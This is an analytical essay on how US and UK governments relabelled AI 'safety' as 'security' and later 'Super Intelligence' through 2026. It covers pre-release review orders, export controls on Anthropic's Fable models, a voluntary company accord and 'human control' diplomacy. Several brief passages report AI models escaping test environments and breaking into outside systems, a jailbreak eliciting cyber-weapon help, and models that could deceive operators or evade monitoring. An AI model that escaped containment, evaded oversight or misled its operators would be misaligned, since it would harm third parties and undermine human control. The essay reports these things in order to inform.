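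Environmental campaigners had considered a similar change of language decades earlier. In 1991 the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued against calling pollution a threat to national security. Deudney wrote that accidents and diseases kill people, but we do not normally call them security threats. Pollution is mostly a side effect of other activities rather than a deliberate harm like an attack. Armed forces are secretive and centralised, but reducing pollution requires changes in farms, factories and homes. A sense of emergency might win attention for a while but would be hard to sustain.

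Deudney also expected a security frame to direct attention abroad, so that Americans might worry more about deforestation in Brazil than about what they had done to their own forests. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, the political scientist Marc Levy similarly warned that the label could send policymakers after "the wrong enemies".

The American center's first year is a fairly close parallel, since its best-known publications were about the faults of Chinese models. The center may have tested American models just as carefully in private, but the public could not tell. Secrecy is part of Deudney's objection, though the British institute's Trends Report shows that a security body does not have to keep everything secret.

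The analogy with pollution works less well for loss of control. The harm can occur without anyone intending it, but an AI system that deceives its operators or evades their monitoring would behave much like an enemy, and methods for catching spies or hackers could help contain it. Researchers have changed their terms to reflect this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, defines AI security to include containing "potentially malicious AI agents", protecting model weights and testing whether models make cyber-attacks more likely.

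A focus on security is therefore more likely to leave out ordinary failures, such as a medical system that misses a disease, a recruitment tool that treats women unfairly, or software that gives a grid operator bad advice. These failures can happen without an attacker and without the system hiding anything. Regulators of medicine, employment or energy can deal with some of them, as British ministers said they should. But those regulators see the finished product, while a fault in the underlying model may affect hundreds of products at once.

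The word "safety" would not guarantee attention to such failures either. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They looked at which terms appeared near "safety", or *anquan* in Chinese, more often than chance would predict. The closest term was "health" in the EU, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. They concluded that governments can share a vocabulary while regulating quite different things.

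Guo and Zhang had expected "bias" and "harm" to appear near "safety" in the American texts, but neither was among the five closest terms. This fits Biden's decision to address civil rights under a separate heading. It also means that dropping the word "safety" removed less in Washington than in London, where the institute's founding paper had explicitly included bias. The American texts include Biden's order, so the results reflect the older vocabulary at least as much as Trump's.

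Securitisation might also lead to less regulation of every kind. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a security frame turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. Companies had noticed how useful this framing was, and Amazon argued in its comments on the AI Action Plan that policies for "technological dynamism and open markets" served national security best. The theory predicts exceptional measures but not which kind, because a government that believes it is in a race can use the same emergency to justify unusual powers over AI companies or unusual freedom for them.

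### What each reading predicts

Few of these writers made precise forecasts, but their arguments imply different things about what governments would do next.

| Reading | Budgets | Testing | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion | Money for testing stagnates while spending on growth rises | Fewer tests before release, and more work to promote national industry | No new duties on developers, and fewer old ones |
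| Same work | Roughly as before | The same main risks and methods | Earlier plans go ahead or fail for reasons unrelated to the name |
| Narrowing | Money moves from fairness and false content to weapons, cyber-attacks and defence | More tests for misuse, few for bias or ordinary failure | Any new duties cover only severe risks |
| Correction | Money goes mainly to infrastructure and the use of AI | Limited, voluntary tests for proven threats | One light national standard, with no rise in serious harm |
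| Translation | More money for severe risks, with support from both parties | More tests, including for loss of control | New rules on severe risks become easier to pass |

By spring 2026, evidence from the British and American institutes supported different interpretations. The British institute's large budget and alignment grants fitted the view that safety work was continuing under a new name, but the lack of an AI bill did not. The American center's flat budget fitted better with the view that safety had become a lower priority, although the administration had asked Congress for a large increase. Both governments had narrowed their work on bias.

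The optimists thought "security" could win support that "safety" could not. If they were right, a law requiring AI companies to submit models for testing should have become more likely. This is the hardest test of their view because such a law would burden the companies, whereas a government can increase a budget or sign another voluntary agreement without upsetting them.

If governments resumed testing AI under the name "security", the new word might not be the reason. Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the consensus about AI had been very different in each year since 2022. He expected it to be "quite different" again in 2026, and compared the swings to changing opinions about COVID. A powerful new model or a serious incident could bring government testing back under almost any name. Evidence that the word itself mattered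 would have to show politicians accepting as "security" a measure they had recently refused as "safety", without a new danger to change their minds.

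## Testing before release returns in 2026 under the word "security"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company considered it too dangerous to release publicly and gave it only to selected organisations. By mid-June Trump had signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine such models before release, and his Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models. In the same weeks, NIST removed "safety" from the name of its research consortium.

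Anthropic and the administration were already in court over a separate dispute. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank in Cairo, the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by naming Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. This dispute makes it harder to tell how much the later action against the company was about hacking.

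Cybersecurity was already first among the "demonstrable risks" on the center's June 2025 task list, and Mythos made that risk much easier to demonstrate. Officials could therefore respond to the model without reviving the old idea of safety.

### The consortium drops "safety"

On 29 May NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. The group would continue some of its previous work but focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI. In its announcement, NIST used "safety" only in the old name, as the Commerce Department had done when it renamed the institute.

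The consortium's task groups have changed less than its aims. NIST restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security and set up another to help build a tool kit for assessing AI's risks and impacts. Other members will draft testing standards, look for gaps in the science of evaluation, and write templates for documenting datasets and models.

NIST kept "bias" in the name of the group that works with the intelligence services, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, although it had removed "AI fairness" from the members' research agreement in 2025. The group will study flaws such as leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, not unfair treatment.

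FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats the change as a further step away from safety. It also points out that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the work has changed. They may not learn much more, because NIST allows members to describe the consortium in public only in words it has approved and wants to see any opinion article before they publish it.

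### The June order

On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had recently backed away from an earlier version, which *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes as an order on "AI safety" inspired partly by Mythos. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. If that draft was the version he had backed away from, a change of vocabulary can't explain why he later signed.

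Much of the order is about defending computer systems. Trump told agencies to speed up the protection of government networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and infrastructure operators would find and fix software flaws. He also told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to hack.

The section on new models gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a review. They first had to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, after consulting officials such as the president's science adviser. A developer can ask for a decision while still working on a model.

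The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The release to the public may come later still.

Trump did not specify what would happen if the tests revealed a serious danger. He stated that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

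The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the order, while "secure" and "security" appear at least five times, not counting headings, job titles and agency names. "Risk" appears only in "insider-risk", the danger that someone with authorised access to a company's model might leak or steal it. Trump also wrote of "responsible AI adoption", though NIST had removed "responsible AI" from its research agreement the year before.

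| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Must report training plans and their own test results | May give the government access before release |
| Which models | At first, any trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on mainly biological data | Those the NSA director designates, using a classified threshold |
| Dangers considered | Weapons, cyber-attacks, evading human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
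| Main agency | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and the homeland security department's cyber agency |
| Words in the title | "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" | "Innovation and Security" |

Trump's review is narrower than Biden's because a model's potential to help someone make a biological weapon or to escape its operators does not qualify it for review. But the government would see the model itself instead of a company's report on it. The American institute had arranged similar access with two companies in 2024. Trump's Commerce Department later played down the idea, and the order restored it.

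*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the government benchmark a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models than Biden's order. A test of what a model can do is better evidence of danger than the amount of computing used to train it. But a company can count its own computing operations, whereas it has to ask the government whether a model crosses a secret threshold.

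### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national from the models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut down both models for everyone.

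According to Rozenshtein's Lawfare analysis, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department did not publish its legal reasoning. It probably relied on a rule that treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose such controls by letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs.

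Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible but uncertain. People who use a model online never receive its weights, which stay on the company's servers, so it is unclear whether giving them access counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who had helped write the AI Action Plan, defended the decision. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working "cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Although Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product "over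 safety".

Anthropic denied that the flaw was serious. The demonstration it had seen consisted essentially of asking Fable to read some code and fix the faults. This revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that perfect protection was probably impossible for any company, and that recalling models for such narrow flaws would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

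The point about consistency is strong. Britain's institute reported in its 2025 Trends Report that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so a government that withdrew models for smaller flaws would have to withdraw nearly all of them. Yet the US government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. It may have known of something worse than what it showed Anthropic, but its letter gave no details.

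Some people suspected that the controls were revenge against the company. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened the government, and described the action as a way to hurt a company that officials disliked.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions set out in a letter from Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company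 broke its promises or circumstances changed.

Lutnick also gave a new meaning to a term from safety research. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, he announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Researchers and the Bletchley signatories use the word to mean that an AI system acts as people intend. A model could be well aligned in that sense and still help a foreign hacker who asked it to, which was the danger Lutnick had in mind.

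### GPT-5.6

The next case involved OpenAI, which was on better terms with Washington. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought this settled whether the administration was singling out Anthropic or creating a policy for the whole industry. The case did make it harder to attribute the government's actions entirely to its feud with Anthropic, although OpenAI had received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

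OpenAI complied reluctantly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, quoted the company as saying it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

### The unpublished framework

The three departments met their 1 August deadline, but the White House kept the resulting framework secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

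Some details of the framework emerged after companies met officials at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that developers can voluntarily submit closed models, which users can reach only through the company, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly does not restrict released open models, which anyone can download.

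This exemption is awkward for a policy about hacking, because nobody can recall copies of an open model, whereas a company can switch off a closed one, as Anthropic had just done. The best open models are also often Chinese. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, answered that a framework based on voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese models, and that officials were separately negotiating limits on their use.

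Open-source developers also had little chance to comment. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials left most of them out when previewing the framework, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Vance had warned in Paris that safety rules might protect companies that already lead the market, and a secret security framework that mainly those companies have read could do the same.

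Protect Democracy, a non-profit that monitors abuses of executive power, sued for the documents. It reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, because companies could train models to do well on them and hackers could learn from them. That does not justify hiding the whole procedure. As a compromise, Tech Policy Press suggested that the benchmarks stay classified but officials publish a rough measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Biden's order had included a public threshold of this kind.

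### Licensing in all but name

In October, Adam Conner argued in Lawfare that the government had created a licensing system without admitting it (*The Many Open Questions*, Conner 2026). Conner heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which had published his longer version of the argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

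Conner bases his argument about licensing on the sequence of events, not on the June order alone. Trump invited companies to submit models, and ten days later his administration showed with Anthropic what it could do to a company that refused a request. OpenAI then limited its launch when officials asked, and waited for their approval before releasing the model widely. In his view, a company would have to be brave after that to treat the framework as optional. Conner also warned that officials could secretly favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model says about politics.

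The think tank accepted that the action over Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that the executive sometimes needs to restrict a dangerous model. It wanted Congress to write the rules, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

People on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as confirmation.

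The administration maintained that it was not licensing AI. It could point to the clause in the June order and to the framework's voluntary design. Sacks presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort. In June Axios called the result a "shadow AI policy", because the White House still said AI should not be regulated while it intervened in one company after another.

The clause in the order protects companies less than it seems to, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises. A later section leaves agencies' other legal powers untouched, so the Commerce Department could use export law ten days later without breaking the order.

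The word "licence" was literally accurate for Anthropic, which could not offer its models to foreigners without one. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the department as later writing that "a license is no longer required". OpenAI's case is less clear, since it agreed to a request. But it agreed two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's best models, and Altman made clear that he had planned an open launch. Conner's description fits June and July well. It is less certain for the period since August, because the public does not know whether a company can decline a review without being punished.

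Few of these critics wanted the government to stay out altogether. Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and based on technical facts. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complained that officials relied on "blunt tools" because they had no standard way to evaluate models and no proportionate remedies. A government testing body had been careful not to certify models as safe in 2023, but by mid-2026 officials were deciding when the public could use a model, without a new law or a published standard.

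Exceptional measures like these are typical of securitisation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the order and the export controls as part of that process, with decisions about who may use frontier models moving out of "open politics". In June 2026 the focus on security gave the government unusual powers over AI companies, although the administration still said it opposed regulation.

It is hard to credit the word "security" with this change, because Trump's officials took up government review of models after a company showed them a new danger with Mythos, and they might have done so under another name. The word probably had more effect on the form of the review. Because the order treats AI as a matter of cyber defence, the NSA decides which models are covered, the tests are classified, and the threshold leaves out other severe risks.

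### A smaller part for the center

The center that Lutnick had named the government's main contact for AI developers played little part in these events. Trump's order does not mention it, and gives the head of NIST, its parent agency, only a consulting role. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. The center was not among the federal bodies named, according to Сизов (2026) in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site.

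Chris Fall resigned that month after three months as the center's director. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason, and *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman would replace him. Both headlines still used "AI safety" for a body that had dropped the term more than a year earlier.

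Fall's departure may have had nothing to do with the June order. But the center lost one appointee after only days in April and another in July, while agencies with much larger budgets and more experience with secret work took over the most urgent decisions. An administration that wanted expert, consistent testing would have had good reason to strengthen the center first.

### British access to unreleased models

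Britain's institute kept working on the dangers that the American order left out, and in 2026 it published research on alignment failures, in which models act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. This research depends on American companies because they make most of the leading models. The institute tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, with Anthropic's consent.

At some point the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release. The request became public when the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times on the Telegraph's story, says that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment, and does not explain why the administration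 made or reversed the request.

Officials may have wanted to limit who knew the details of powerful hacking tools, even though Britain is one of the closest American intelligence allies. The unpublished framework may also have been a factor. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

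The episode showed how weak the British institute's position was, despite its secure budget and some of the best testers in government. A foreign government could ask companies to withhold their models, and British law gave the institute no power to demand access. Adopting the word "security", which Washington preferred, had not protected the institute's access.

Reuters saw the reversal as a softer American position on international "AI safety efforts". The administration was becoming stricter at home. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, although Trump had repeatedly rejected binding safety requirements.

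## "Super Intelligence" and "human control" from September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The same day, he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on how companies should check their most advanced models. Governments had spent the previous three years arguing over whether to pair "AI" with "safety", "security", "action" or "impact". By the end of November the American, Chinese and British governments were also talking about keeping humans in control of AI. Trump had left the danger of losing that control out of his review of new models in June.

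### A new name for all AI

Executive Order 14434 applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents across the executive branch. Agencies must use the new term to the "maximum extent permitted by law", as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. The order does not change statutes, which only Congress can amend. Existing regulations, contracts, grants and earlier presidential orders also keep their wording, so the White House's June order on reviewing new models still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

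Trump gave the new term the definition of "artificial intelligence" in an existing law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. It requires no particular level of ability, so it fits a spam filter as well as the most advanced model. Wiley concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies federal law covers.

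The order justified the new name by claiming that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The name was also meant to reflect the "limitless opportunities" that these technologies create for Americans. Biden's order had opened with AI's "promise and peril", but the passages Giella quotes from Trump's order mention only the promise. Trump was a little more cautious when he spoke about the name on 4 December. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said, adding that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

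The order did not directly continue the removal of "safety" from official names, since an agency can still write about "SI safety" or "SI security". Its main drawback is confusion with the older term "superintelligence", usually written as one word, which researchers and companies use for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Many warnings about loss of control concern such systems. A federal official passing on one of these warnings now has to explain that it is about superintelligence and not about Super Intelligence, which the government already uses every day.

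The confusion could also affect lawmaking. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Under the federal definition, that ban would have covered spam filters. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, only for a frontier language model that had come close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

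California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with his own order, under which state agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government prefers. Companies that report safety incidents under California's SB 53 now deal with different terms at the state and federal levels. Wiley expects similar problems with international industry standards and companies' own compliance programmes. For now this is mostly an inconvenience, because "SI" in a new federal document and "AI" in an old contract mean the same thing.

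That could change if Congress adopts a new legal definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one. Kratsios was also to recommend how to apply it across the executive branch. Wiley expects the changes to reach the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards and behind research at the energy department and the National Science Foundation, so it would matter whether the new definition is broader or narrower.

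The 60 days ran out on 28 November. Eight days later, no new definition had taken effect, and Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the meaning of the term. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since he could have sent the president a draft without publishing it. Lieu's promise suggests that at least some members of Congress would resist a new definition.

Agencies have mostly complied, but inconsistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its project on the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The energy department announced research awards to advance Super Intelligence, but half of the 12 projects it listed for its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. NIST said it was working to update its communications. Trump took the change more seriously than some of his officials and described people who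 still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy".

### Six companies promise to check themselves

The accord was a response to a bad summer for the AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond the environments meant to contain them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called these incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

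Trump, several cabinet members and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the companies' leaders at the White House. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Trump, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the American center, did not sign.

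The text has one page of commitments and one of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks.

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure models do not hack into systems in unintended ways |
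| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Confirm that the controls work as planned and that someone fixes the problems they reveal |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the company's teams and both sets of auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed |

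Under the first layer, the companies are to watch for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The Commerce Department had listed the same three subjects, in the same order, as "demonstrable risks" in June 2025. The companies are also to watch the models' own behaviour, which neither that list nor Trump's June 2026 order had covered. The incidents of the summer had since demonstrated the risk of a model breaking into a system on its own initiative.

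"Alignment" seems to have its usual technical meaning in the accord, whereas in July Lutnick used it to mean a model's agreement with American interests. Zuckerberg said the companies wanted people to be confident that "the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Bias and false content, the other two parts of the old safety agenda, do not appear in any of the four layers.

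The outside audit and the board committee are the most useful parts, because a company can ignore its own staff. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team that only confirms that controls are working would not have solved that problem, but an auditor who reports to independent directors might have, if the directors were willing to overrule the executives.

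In another respect, the companies promised less than they had in Seoul, where they agreed to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce enough. The four layers require companies to find and fix problems but set no point at which a company must stop training or hold back a model.

### What happens to a company that breaks the accord

The accord creates no new legal requirement and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to "a constitution", although, unlike a constitution, it can't be enforced in court. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but promised to follow them either way.

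Those involved disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. David Sacks, still advising Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, who had warned in Paris that regulation could kill the industry, spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

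A voluntary promise to this administration may constrain companies more than the text suggests. After the export controls on Anthropic in June, a company that openly ignored the accord could reasonably expect similar trouble. But that threat depends on what officials want, and they had never said they would use it to enforce outside audits.

Deadlines were added to the accord on 3 December, more than two months after the signing. They make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, though the accord still has no penalty for missing one. A Senate bill would have gone further by making safety reviews mandatory, but its opponents blocked it.

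Much of the press called the agreement a safety accord. Mascellino put "safety" in the headline, as did Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described the contents as "voluntary commitments to AI safety practices" in its newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Associated Press focused on enforcement instead, in Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

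The document's official titles avoid the word "safety". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the second title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". But the signatories agreed that every company is responsible for developing its technology "safely". Mascellino adds that they will meet regularly to establish best practices for "AI safety", though that phrase may be the reporter's and not the accord's.

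The word "safety" caused no difficulty in the room. Huang, who was sitting beside Trump, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." British ministers had been making almost the same argument about trust since 2025, but they usually said "security" instead.

Companies can be blunter when the law requires it. A company planning to sell shares to the public must warn investors about serious risks. Anthropic's draft prospectus, which leaked that week, described possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The accord, which Trump presented as proof that the industry could govern itself, did not require any of the six companies to write anything comparable.

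### The center's third name

By November the American testing body had its third name in a year and a half, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials kept the words "innovation" and "standards", swapped their order and changed the rest to match Trump's new term. The change has little to do with safety, a word that had already been dropped from the name in June 2025.

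The Associated Press reported in November that the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing research, and had staff who reported to the White House.

This could weaken the accord too. Outside auditors need agreed methods for testing whether a model can help with a pathogen or will break out of a test environment, and developing them was the center's main job. If the center no longer publishes, auditors will have to rely on the companies they are auditing, on private testing firms or on foreign institutes such as Britain's.

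Staff who report to the White House may get faster decisions, and direct access to the president's advisers could give testing more influence. But reporting to the White House also makes the results harder for outsiders to trust. A finding that one company's model is dangerous and a rival's is not would be worth a lot of money, and many people would want to know whether scientists or political advisers had reached it.

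Giella reports that, in addition to the center's work, the administration set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The June review also involves an intelligence agency, the NSA, which helps to run it.

### "Human control" between Washington and Beijing

Kratsios presented the American position on international AI rules at the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Wiley, he argued that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, and pointed to American work on model testing, cybersecurity and harmful uses of AI. The administration was more willing to deal directly with China. After a summit that month, it announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported.

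Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two governments described the talks differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave a third version, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, reported this in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), using the new official term, "SI", in the headline. It also reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

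These accounts are compatible, but they describe different promises. In military policy, human control usually means that a person makes or approves decisions such as whether to fire a weapon. For safety researchers, it means that people can correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. An army could meet the military definition and still have a serious safety problem, for example if officers approved every strike on the advice of a model that was misleading them.

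Bessent's version is also weaker than the headline, because an officer who has a few seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The Chinese wording is broader, since it also covers civilian systems, and vaguer, since it does not specify which humans should be in control. The Chinese government already tests AI systems largely to keep politically sensitive content out of them, so it could count state control over models' output as human control.

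The phrase "human control" appeals to diplomats partly because almost nobody argues in public for AI that humans cannot control. Unlike "safety", it has no association with bias or misinformation, so Trump could accept it without seeming to return to Biden's policy. It also does not require an enemy, as "security" does, which is useful when each side regards the other as its main enemy.

It also leaves out a lot, as a few examples show. The first two columns use the British government's meanings of "safety" in 2023 and "security" in 2025.

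| Example | "Safety" | "Security" | "Human control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist gets a model's help in making a pathogen | Covered | Covered | Not covered, because the terrorist is in control |
| A model breaks out of a test and into another company's systems | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruitment tool treats women unfairly | Covered | Excluded | Not covered, if its operators could correct it |
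| A medical system misses a disease | Covered | Doubtful | Covered only if doctors cannot overrule it |

Loss of control is the risk that "human control" describes best and "security" describes worst. Governments that spoke only of human control would have the opposite problem, because the term doesn't cover a criminal who gets a model to follow his orders.

### Burnham's proposal

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the strongest official statement about human control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction.

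People inside the industry had similar fears. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI, Giella reports. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Meta had signed the White House accord two months earlier, and the accord's four layers would at least require someone to watch for such self-improvement. But human checks become less useful if each new system is harder to understand than the last.

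Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", named after the city where he had been mayor. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which moves the subject closer to the centre of government than it was when the technology secretary announced the institute's new name.

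Two of the compact's four subjects, independent checks and oversight, resemble promises American companies made in the White House accord. That may help Burnham win Trump's endorsement, since Trump has signed a similar text. It could also tempt the negotiators to settle for what companies say they are already doing.

The G20 works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, China, Russia and India, could weaken the text. In New Delhi nine months earlier, the declaration had to leave out any mention of risks for ninety countries to endorse it. Burnham has a better chance of keeping some substance because the Chinese government has used almost the same words about human control, and because every government now has the incidents of 2026 as examples to discuss. Kratsios's objection to new international structures is an obstacle to agreement on anything more than principles.

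| Text or statement | Who has a duty | What the duty is | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
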